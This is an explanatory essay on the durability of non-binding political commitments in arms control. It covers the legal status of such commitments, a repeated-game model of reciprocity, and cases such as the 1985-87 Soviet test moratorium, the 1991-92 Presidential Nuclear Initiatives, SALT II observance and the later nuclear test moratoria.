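# Durability of Non-Binding Political Commitments in Arms Control

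## What a politically binding commitment is and how to tell whether it has lasted

Arms control is the attempt by states to limit the weapons and forces they hold against each other, or at least to make them more predictable. States do much of this through treaties. A treaty or other instrument is legally binding if breaking it breaches international law. Governments also make politically binding commitments, which states expect each other to keep but can break without breaching international law. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European and North American states made promises about borders, military exercises and human rights, is one example. Another is the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which supplier states have restricted missile exports since 1987. Other commitments with the same legal status collapsed within months, so lack of legal force alone cannot explain how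 long a commitment lasts.

Legally binding and politically binding commitments also differ less than their names suggest. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, point out that international law has few provisions for enforcing any agreement, and that very few treaties contain specific remedies for a violation. A government facing a broken arms treaty can withdraw, impose sanctions, rebuild the forces it gave up or, at the extreme, go to war. It can try most of these responses when a political commitment is broken, too. A treaty adds a legal claim and, with it, a right to countermeasures, which are steps against the offender that would otherwise be unlawful.

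### How drafters mark the difference

An agreement is legally binding if the states that made it intended it to be, so drafters signal that intent. In a treaty they write "each Party shall notify", while in a political text they write "participating States will notify" or "should notify". Political texts usually omit ratification, and they are not registered with the United Nations, which Article 102 of the UN Charter requires for treaties. The Helsinki Final Act states that it is "not eligible for registration under Article 102".

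How much legal weight such signs carry is unsettled. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, took up "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau to lead the study. It provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026 (International Law Commission, 2026). They cover written agreements between states, between international organizations, or between the two, and the core of the definition is that such an agreement "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, an agreement without legal force may still help a court interpret a treaty or have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. Fife (2026), who presented the text as chair of the drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally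 Binding International Agreements* that the jurists avoided treaty vocabulary, as drafters of such agreements do, by writing "participants" for "parties" and "adoption" for "conclusion".

Forteau had proposed that an express statement by all the parties that their agreement is or is not legally binding should be sufficient to establish their intention. The Commission kept this rule only for statements that an agreement is not binding, and changed "sufficient" to "normally sufficient" because the rest of a text may contradict the disclaimer, as a clause sending disputes to a court would. The members disagreed over whether a disclaimer creates a presumption. A document's title is also weak evidence of whether it is binding. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty. Some disclaimers cover only part of a document.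 Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, mentions two codes of conduct against piracy that each disclaim legal force for all but one provision.

These puzzles probably matter less for arms control than for most fields, since governments negotiating about their own weapons tend to be careful about whether a text is binding. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, goes further and considers disputed cases rare and peculiar in general. The Commission's work is unfinished. In 2027, Forteau is to propose the list of indicators for texts that don't expressly state whether they are binding, along with conclusions on what legal consequences a non-binding agreement can have. On 26 October 2026, governments began debating the work done so far, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*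 (2026).

The Commission's definition excludes two kinds of commitment that matter for arms control. It leaves out pledges by private bodies, such as companies. It also requires an agreement, but a good deal of nuclear restraint has consisted of one government announcing a step and inviting its rival to match it. Such an announcement is normally a political commitment, but it can be legally binding if the government intends to be bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

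### Why states choose the political form

Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) gave what has become the standard explanation of why governments choose informal agreements. They do so to settle matters quickly and quietly, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, to avoid a formal and visible national pledge, and to stay free to modify or even renounce the agreement later. Lipson argued that the importance of the subject does not determine whether an agreement is formal, since the United States and the Soviet Union resolved the Cuban missile crisis by informal agreement.

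Lipson's category, however, is wider than political commitments. It ranges from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, which a US president makes without the Senate's consent to a treaty. Kartchner and Pitman explain that these executive agreements bind the United States in law. Some of the advantages Lipson lists therefore come from avoiding the legislature and others from avoiding legal obligation, and a government can bypass its legislature while still being legally bound.

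The legislature is often the bigger obstacle for an American president. When Kartchner and Pitman wrote, the Senate had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and START II, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had stalled before entering into force. Political commitments looked like a way around the legislature, but Congress had already limited their use. A 1993 law barred the president from reducing US forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation. A political commitment therefore saves more time when it concerns exports, notifications or conduct than when it requires giving up weapons.

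Easy revision can make a political commitment more or less durable. If no legislature approved the text, none has to approve an amendment, so participants can update the rules at an ordinary meeting as technology changes. But a new government can abandon the entire commitment just as easily.

Informal promises can also be too vague to guide anyone. Lipson cites the Basic Principles Agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972 to set out rules for US–Soviet relations. Its wording was ambiguous, and it seemed to show that the United States had accepted the Soviet position on competition in other regions, when it had not. The political scientist Alexander George called this part of it "a pseudoagreement".

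Later research has documented low visibility better than any other advantage of non-binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) is the first empirical study of US non-binding agreements and uses two new databases that together hold more than 3,000 of them. The executive branch had not collected these agreements centrally or reported them systematically to Congress, so the three scholars had to send freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies and sue three departments.

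Since 19 September 2023, the US executive branch has had to report qualifying non-binding instruments to Congress and generally publish them, according to Legis1, a website that follows Congress. But Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists exceptions for agreements made by the Defense Department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies, which are the bodies most likely to make quiet military arrangements. Any count of American political commitments in this field is therefore still likely to be too low. The missing commitments may also differ from the well-known ones in how long they last.

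### The cost in credibility

Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, starts from the observation that states routinely leave out treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement, and monitoring, even though each would make the consequences of breaking a promise more serious. This is puzzling because, if promises between states are hard to enforce, governments should want to make them as believable as they can.

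Guzman's explanation turns on who receives the penalty. When a company breaks a contract, it pays damages, and what it loses the other company gains. When a state breaks an agreement it mostly loses reputation, and the wronged state cannot bank that loss. For the two states taken together the penalty is pure waste. A short calculation brings out the trade-off. Let B be the joint gain if both sides comply, p the chance of a violation that destroys this gain, and L the unrecovered penalty that follows. The agreement is then worth, to the two together,

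V = (1 − p) × B − p × L.

In an invented example, B is 100. As a political commitment, the agreement carries a 20 percent risk of violation and a penalty of 10, so V is 80 − 2 = 78. Making it a treaty raises the penalty to 80. If the treaty lowers the risk only to 15 percent, V falls to 85 − 12 = 73, and two sensible governments will prefer the political commitment. If it lowers the risk to 5 percent, V rises to 95 − 4 = 91, and they should sign the treaty. With these figures, the treaty is better if it brings the risk below about 12 percent.

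The argument explains the choice without assuming bad faith. But it depends on the premise, which Guzman accepts without trying to prove, that a non-binding agreement influences states less than a treaty would, all else equal. Practitioners seem to share this premise. Kartchner and Pitman warned that American allies might see informal arms control as a sign of a "less serious" US attitude to its security obligations, and thought Russia might refuse to change its nuclear posture without formal, written assurances.

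Guzman's account also makes the historical record harder to interpret. If governments choose the political form when they think they may later want to leave, political commitments will end sooner than treaties even if the form itself does nothing to shorten them. Someone who compared only lifespans would wrongly attribute the difference to the form rather than to the governments' earlier doubts.

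### Form, depth and structure

Raustiala separates an agreement's legal form from its depth and structure, so "non-binding" does not have to mean "weak". Raustiala treats legal form as either binding or non-binding, with nothing in between. Depth is how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they were already doing. Structure is its arrangements for monitoring conduct and dealing with violations. Depth and structure are matters of degree, and either can be high or low whether or not the agreement is legally binding.

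An agreement's legal form can be misleading about how much it demands. The US–Russian Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 was legally binding, but it codified reductions that both presidents had already announced and had no verification system of its own. The 1988 Basel Accord, which had no legal force, demanded a good deal of international banks by setting minimum levels of capital for them.

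Because a political commitment creates no legal obligation, an assessment of its durability looks at the arrangements participants have made to support it. Reciprocity means that each side keeps its restraint because the other does, and for as long as the other does. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether states are keeping the commitment. A review meeting is a scheduled meeting at which participants examine how they have carried out the commitment. A secretariat is a permanent staff that serves all the participants, rather than one government doing the clerical work for the rest. None of these requires a treaty, and governments can add any of them after the original promise.

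### Three tests of durability

A commitment's durability is better measured by how long it passes three separate tests than by its age, because governments seldom withdraw a promise that has stopped mattering.

A commitment is endorsed if its participants still affirm it, in joint statements or national policy. Evidence of this is easy to find but is the weakest kind, since affirming a promise takes almost no effort. A commitment is observed if its participants' conduct still fits the promise. This is harder to establish because military conduct is often secret and can fit a promise for unrelated reasons. For example, a state that pledged to do what it already intended will comply as long as its plans stay the same. The best evidence therefore comes from times when a participant had a reason to break the promise and did not. A commitment is maintained if its participants keep up its rules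 and meetings, for instance by revising a list of controlled technology as the technology changes.

A commitment that passes all three tests is alive. One that participants still endorse but no longer observe or maintain is hollow. A commitment has ended when participants withdraw their endorsement or let it expire. This is not necessarily a failure, since states sometimes replace a political commitment with a treaty. A single label often doesn't describe a real case well. Participants may respect a rule for years after they stop updating it, or one state may break a promise that thirty others keep. In such cases, it is better to specify which test was failed and which states failed it.

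The understanding that ended the Cuban missile crisis can serve as a test case. By the end of 1970 it had lasted eight years without a secretariat or scheduled review meetings. The two governments had reaffirmed it that year, the United States had not invaded Cuba, and no Soviet missiles had returned. A private exchange about a suspected submarine base at Cienfuegos had also clarified what the understanding covered.

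## Restraint matched by a rival without negotiation

The Cuban understanding held without a court to enforce it, most likely because each side could answer a breach in kind. The United States would have dropped its promise not to invade if Soviet missiles had returned, and the Soviet Union would have had no reason to keep its missiles away if the United States had prepared an invasion. Reciprocity can also work without negotiation, when one government takes a step and invites its rival to match it. Such reciprocal unilateral measures usually come without an agreed text, inspections or meetings, so they are a good test of how much reciprocity can do alone.

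### The repeated-game condition

Game theorists model the problem as a repeated game in which two rival states choose, in each period, whether to arm or abstain. A state gets T if it arms while the other abstains, R if both abstain and P if both arm, where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. A state that abstains while the other arms does worst. If the game were played only once, both states would arm, because each does better by arming whatever the other does.

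Repetition changes this, because a state that cheats today loses its rival's restraint later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor d, which is the value today, between 0 and 1, of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A patient government that expects the rivalry to continue has a d close to 1. Suppose the rival takes k periods to notice a breach and respond, and then arms permanently.

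A state that keeps abstaining gets R in every period. The whole stream is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth

[T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if R ≥ T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k. Moving the terms with d^k to one side gives d^k × (T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

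The numerator is the gain from a period of unanswered cheating, and the denominator is the fall in payoff when the rival answers. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.50. If the rival answers after one period, d must be at least 0.50. If it takes four periods, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.50, about 0.84. Slow detection can therefore undo a promise that both governments would otherwise keep. A government with a d of 0.90 would keep its promise if the rival took six periods to answer, but not if it took seven.

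The condition must hold for both states. A state that gains nothing by arming alone (T no larger than R) has no reason to cheat on a rival that abstains, however slowly the rival would respond, though it will still arm if the rival does. If a state would rather see both arm than both abstain (P larger than R), the fraction is above 1, so no amount of patience will sustain restraint.

The model assumes that states make no mistakes, but a real government can take an innocent movement for a breach, and if its response is permanent, one false alarm ends the restraint for good. Real governments often ask about a suspected breach before responding, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Cienfuegos. The model keeps the payoffs fixed, although a new weapon can raise T, and a long head start can leave the cheater better off even after the rival responds. It treats each state as a single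 decision-maker, with no legislature or defence ministry. The model is also less useful for explaining how restraint begins than how it lasts. If both sides are arming, neither gains by stopping alone, so one must accept a temporary loss in the hope that the other will stop too.

### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

On 10 June 1985, three months after becoming leader of the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Ronald Reagan to propose that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop unilaterally, and he announced this publicly the next day. The moratorium was to run from 6 August to 1 January 1986, and to continue after that if the United States also stopped testing.

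Although the United States went on testing, Gorbachev renewed the moratorium in January 1986, as part of a proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and again in August 1986 and January 1987. Some historians also count an extension in May 1986, in his speech on the Chernobyl accident. He ended the moratorium after an American test in February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, counts more than 20 American tests during the 19-month moratorium. A leader who insisted on strict reciprocity would have resumed testing much sooner. Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that he wanted "to break the vicious circle" in arms control, which suggests that he was seeking better relations as well as a test ban.

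The United States objected partly to the timing. Some officials in Washington believed that the Soviet Union had run an unusually large number of tests just before the moratorium, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. The United States was also partway through a nuclear modernisation programme that Reagan had announced in 1981, which included a revived B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet programme dated from the late 1970s and had slowed. A joint halt would therefore have placed the same restriction on both sides but set back the United States much more.

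Some officials suspected that the real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence project. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit outlined how test limits could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

The offer looked worse because an earlier Soviet moratorium had collapsed. Jack Matlock, later the US ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many in the administration remembered the moratorium Nikita Khrushchev had started in 1958 and abruptly abandoned three years later, and were determined "never to be taken in again". Although a large nuclear explosion is hard to hide, their worry makes sense in the repeated game because k includes the time needed to answer a breach as well as to notice it. A state that prepares a series of tests during a moratorium can gain a lead while its rival is still getting a test site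 ready.

Moscow also told Washington and the public about the moratorium at practically the same time, which Matlock thought was typical Soviet procedure when it expected no agreement. American officials dismissed the moratorium as a "grandstand call", but they too sought publicity. After Gorbachev's letter arrived, they hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada so that the White House could announce it before his statement. The Soviet news agency TASS called the invitation a distraction.

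A quieter announcement probably would not have changed the result. In December 1985, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. For a government that believed this, the payoff when both sides tested (P) was larger than the payoff when neither did (R), so the Soviet Union could not have secured a matching halt through patience or tact.

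The Soviet moratorium may have had later effects even though the United States did not match it. American and Soviet experts on testing met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate in stages on nuclear testing. They exchanged visits to their test sites in January 1988, ran a joint experiment in measuring explosions later that year, and in 1990 ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions.

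Bidgood and Revill think that the moratorium helped revive the subject. But Reagan had already proposed exchanges of visits in September 1984, and the talks followed the American verification agenda more closely than Gorbachev's call for a halt. Tong Zhao, a contributor to the same study, gives Washington much of the credit because it engaged with the technical obstacles. The moratorium's effect on opinion seems better supported. The political scientist Alan Collins argued that Western distrust of Soviet motives began to weaken because the Soviet Union kept to the moratorium while the United States went on testing.

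### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92

The United States made the next large unilateral offer. On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the country would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for battlefields and naval combat, and destroy many of them. He intended to do this whether or not the Soviet Union followed, but he listed the steps he hoped it would take. Gorbachev answered with pledges of his own on 5 October. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December, Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and the next day the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, reaffirmed Gorbachev's pledges and added to them. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

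| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range, ground-launched | Destroy all | Destroy all artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles | Reaffirm Gorbachev's pledge |
| Naval tactical | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; store these and naval aircraft weapons, and destroy some | Destroy a third of the sea-based weapons |
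| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central storage and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Air-delivered tactical | Keep bombs in Europe | Propose that both sides move them to storage | Destroy half; store the other half if the United States reciprocates |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers, and missiles due for retirement, off alert; cancel two mobile missile programmes | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; go 1,000 warheads below the treaty limit | Stop making existing types of long-range air- and sea-launched cruise missiles |

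Gorbachev also promised a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which helped to prompt the US law of October 1992 that suspended American testing.

In the autumn of 1991, Washington and Moscow both wanted Soviet nuclear weapons in fewer places and under firmer control. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, reports that US intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup attempt and that Washington was unsure who controlled the arsenal. Moscow had its own scare when an Azerbaijani opposition movement tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, as Sokov and Potter describe in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. The Soviet military had already started moving tactical weapons out of most of the outlying republics. A treaty could have taken years, and neither government thought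 it had that long.

Many of these weapons had also lost their supporters. A US Joint Staff study recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and trouble-prone, and because conventional weapons had become accurate enough to replace them. A Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis.

Corin reports that sceptics think both countries would have made the same cuts without any pledges. The United States had retired several tactical systems before Bush spoke, and the Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the weapons on Moscow's list would have become obsolete anyway. If so, neither side had much to gain by keeping the weapons, whatever the other did, and reciprocity did little to cause the cuts.

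The sceptics are probably right about nuclear artillery and less so about the rest. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, and his staff considered ground- and sea-based tactical weapons abroad essential for reassuring allies. Civilians in his department also insisted on keeping many of the naval cruise missile warheads in storage when the military chiefs were ready to destroy them all. In Moscow, senior officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's circle had to persuade them. A visible American cut surely made that easier. Some of the weapons might have gone anyway, but without the exchange they would probably have gone later and with more argument.

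### What the two sides carried out

The United States had withdrawn the weapons by 1992 and in 2003 finished destroying those it had promised to destroy, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It had planned to finish by 1998 but extended the deadline twice, apparently because it lacked money and dismantling capacity. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent all the Soviet tactical weapons on their soil to Russia by July 1992, as they had pledged.

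The cuts were very large, but nobody outside the two governments knows exactly how large. Corin puts the number of weapons withdrawn at perhaps 17,000 and cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler. These show the American tactical arsenal falling from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and Moscow's falling from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. Handler's estimates imply a total cut of between about 16,900 and 23,600, while Sokov and Potter speak of at least 25,000. The difference between 17,000 and 25,000 is larger than the entire American tactical arsenal of 1991. Even the American figures conflict. Handler understood the United States to have pledged to destroy its whole stock of 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but US documents record that it had dismantled 1,170 of them by 1997.

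The presidents had made their promises in fractions and categories without saying how many weapons they started with, so later claims about compliance meant little. In 2004, Russia told a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent and had almost finished. A 75 percent cut would leave 3,000 weapons if the Soviet Union had 12,000 in 1991, the Arms Control Association's lowest estimate, and more than 5,400 if it had 21,700. The two sides exchanged some data on percentages through a NATO–Russia forum from 1997 but stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999.

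The United States and Russia also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. To the United States it meant sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons, while to Russia it meant any site run by the defence ministry department that guards nuclear warheads, including some at naval bases. Russia could therefore declare in 2005 that all its tactical weapons were in central storage, although an American official might have considered some of them to be almost at the pier. The presidents had not defined the phrase or set up a body to interpret it.

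The US State Department complained in June 2005 that Russia had not said publicly how much progress it had made in destroying its nuclear artillery shells, mines and air-defence warheads. Washington could not show that the weapons still existed. In 2007, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the Russian general in charge of warhead storage, said that Russia had eliminated the warheads for ground-launched weapons and had made an overall cut of 75 percent, more than the 64 percent it had promised, but outsiders could not check either claim.

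U.S. complaints later faded. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported, apparently in 2022, that the State Department had found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. The U.S. State Department (2023) still gave them a separate heading in its annual compliance report. But the finding was one government's judgement and did not provide the missing numbers.

Russia's official position on the initiatives did not always match its conduct. In October 2004 it declared that it no longer considered itself bound, and a foreign ministry official described the pledges as a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think that Russia nevertheless completed the promised cuts two or three years later, so for a time it was carrying out a commitment it had stopped endorsing. In February 2018, for no obvious reason, the ministry announced that the initiatives "remain fully relevant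 for us today". The two sides never maintained the commitment through regular reviews or updates to its terms.

Under the repeated-game model, it is surprising that these commitments survived. Warheads in a guarded bunker are much harder to observe than a nuclear test, so k was very long, and each side should have gained by cheating. The best explanation is probably that the temptation to cheat was small for most of these weapons. It was larger for naval weapons, which both sides left themselves room to redeploy. Bush had promised to keep them off ships only in "normal circumstances", and Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could return them to sea "if necessary". Russia has since built missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, though Sokov and Potter saw no reason in 2018 to think that it had deployed them with nuclear warheads.

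### Why Gorbachev answered and Reagan did not

Bidgood and Revill compare these two cases with a third, Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969. They suggest that a government is more likely to win trust if it discusses its step privately before announcing it. They also suggest that a rival is more likely to match the step if both sides are at similar stages of modernisation and the step requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. They offer only general hypotheses and warn that their findings have limited application because they studied just three cases, all American or Soviet.

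The warning should be taken seriously, because almost every condition improved at once between 1985 and 1991. By the time of Bush's speech, the two countries had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and had just signed START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries were short of money, and Bush had dealt with Gorbachev since 1985. Comparing the two years cannot separate the effects of these influences.

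The evidence that private contact helps is weaker than it first appears. Bush gave less notice than Gorbachev had. Gorbachev's letter went to Reagan the day before the public announcement. In Bush's case, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of 27 September, Bush telephoned later that day, and the broadcast followed in the evening. The call let Bush explain the plan and hear Gorbachev's reaction, but Bidgood and Revill say it isn't clear whether the call, the good relationship or the size of the American cuts did most to make the offer credible. Nixon seems to have given Moscow no advance notice, yet Soviet diplomats soon came to accept a separate ban on biological weapons. Private contact may help only when the rival already welcomes the offer.

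Similar stages of modernisation seem to matter more, at least for explaining refusal. Reagan cited the supposed gap in testing as a reason to refuse. In the repeated game, a state in the middle of a weapons programme has a larger T. If T rises from 5 to 9 in the earlier example and the rival responds after one period, the minimum d rises from 0.50 to 0.75. By 1991, both countries had largely finished their build-ups. However, Bidgood and Revill concede that the influence of weapons development on the 1991 exchange "remains unclear", and fear of losing control of the Soviet arsenal may have been enough to bring about the exchange.

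Steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse help show sincerity, since a government that is bluffing is less likely to destroy weapons it values. They also give a rival time to respond before it falls far behind. Gorbachev could end his moratorium with a single order, but a state that has dismantled its warheads needs time to rebuild them. The quarrel over central storage concerned weapons that the pledges allowed Russia to keep.

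Nixon's case shows that even destroying one's own weapons does not guarantee that a rival will show the same restraint. The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Sergei Rogov, a Russian scholar of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them.

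American presidents have twice tried to repeat the 1991 method. In November 2001, George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin deep cuts in long-range weapons without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives. Putin agreed to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, and the result was the very short Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. In January 2013, Barack Obama proposed that the two presidents lower their treaty limits on warheads by about a third through a joint declaration, which would not have needed Senate approval. Russia refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Moscow distrusts informal arrangements and prefers negotiated treaties.

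Blix, in *Can arms control survive this dangerous age of war and rearmament*, recommends parallel pledges on nuclear weapons today, citing 1991 as the precedent. Bidgood and Revill think rivals are less likely to match a nuclear offer now, because the nuclear-armed states are again modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. They expect a better chance when money and political support for those programmes level off.

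## Observing limits when no treaty is in force

The 1991 pledges lacked starting numbers and agreed definitions. States can avoid both problems by promising to keep to the limits of a treaty they have already negotiated, even if it has expired or never entered into force. Their negotiators have already spent years settling the numbers, definitions and counting rules, and governments can use these even when the treaty is not legally binding.

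Counting rules matter because states often want to limit things they cannot see. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries. Under SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type would count as a multiple-warhead launcher. The rule could overstate a country's forces, but both sides could apply it from satellite photographs and reach much the same total. In the repeated game, such a rule helps a rival notice a breach sooner and makes false alarms less likely.

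Some of these commitments may also carry a limited legal obligation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Lawyers dispute how much this forbids. The rule can apply to states that have signed the test-ban treaty without ratifying it, but not to India and Pakistan, which never signed, or to treaties that have expired.

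### SALT II, 1979–86

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings for those that carried multiple-warhead missiles or long-range cruise missiles. The United States declared that it already had 2,283 launchers and bombers, and the Soviet Union declared 2,504. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and it never held one.

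Both governments had each announced that they would keep observing their first agreement on missile launchers, from SALT I, after it expired in October 1977. Carter now said that the United States would observe SALT II if the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in May 1982 he adopted much the same policy, promising not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Soviet government gave a similar assurance.

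The United States and the Soviet Union observed only part of SALT II. The Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250, which would have required it to give up 254 launchers or bombers, and Washington instead held it to the 2,504 it had declared in 1979. The treaty's lower ceilings on particular weapons did affect American conduct. When the submarine *Alaska* was ready for sea trials in 1985, its 24 missile tubes would have taken the United States to 1,214 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, above the ceiling of 1,200. Reagan had the navy dismantle an older submarine with 16 tubes, which brought the count down to 1,198. Some officials had wanted to store the older submarine so that it could return to service, so the decision to dismantle it is fairly good evidence that the administration was observing the limit.

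By then Reagan had told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating its political commitment to the treaty. One charge concerned the SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile and treated a missile as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or launch weight differed from an existing type's by more than five percent. Moscow had already used its allowance on another missile and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an old one. Washington disagreed and complained that Soviet engineers were encrypting test-flight data that would have helped settle the question. The shared definition narrowed the dispute to a question about measurements.

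The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would now base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. He also retired two more submarines, citing their cost, so American forces stayed within the limits for another six months. Under the treaty's rules, the United States then had 1,190 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and 130 bombers with long-range cruise missiles, which together equalled the combined ceiling of 1,320. It exceeded that ceiling on 28 November, when the air force brought a 131st such bomber into service.

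Moscow replied that it would keep to the limits for the time being. Reagan had said he expected no appreciable growth in American forces, and neither side rushed to add launchers before they agreed on lower ceilings in the 1991 START treaty. It is hard to say how far the alleged violations caused the American decision. Many in the administration had disliked the treaty from the start, and the air force had cruise missiles to put on its bombers. But Reagan kept to the limits for about two years after first accusing Moscow of breaking them, so the accusations alone were not enough to make him abandon the limits.

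### Nuclear test moratoria since the 1990s

Compliance with the limit on nuclear testing is much easier to measure, because the limit is zero. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Most nuclear-armed states have nevertheless acted much as if the treaty were in force. Moscow last announced a test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996.

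The treaty's monitoring network is already operating despite the missing ratifications. An organisation in Vienna runs hundreds of stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material. They detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the network works better than the treaty's negotiators expected. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

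#### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and declared a moratorium on testing within weeks. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999, they agreed to continue these separate moratoria unless "extraordinary events" put a country's supreme interests at risk. Neither has tested again, although they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir three months after signing and have been through several crises since, including an exchange of air and missile strikes in May 2025.

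India had at least one reason to resume testing. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had produced much less energy than the government claimed, and called for more tests. The government rejected this. Testing would also have put at risk the civilian nuclear trade that the main supplier states had opened to India in 2008, after it reaffirmed its moratorium. That trade probably explains Indian restraint better than anything Pakistan has done. When Pakistan proposed in 2016 to turn the two countries' moratoria into a bilateral agreement, India did not accept.

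Rabia Akhtar, a contributor to the study by Bidgood and Revill, concludes from the India–Pakistan experience that unilateral steps may never lead to a negotiated agreement. Akhtar thinks they can still buy time and signal that a government does not mean to escalate. The test moratoria fit that description well.

#### The American threat to test

On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. As Lewis and Stein pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), the Department of Energy does nuclear testing, and some people thought Trump was talking about missiles. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then told officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations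 for Russian tests.

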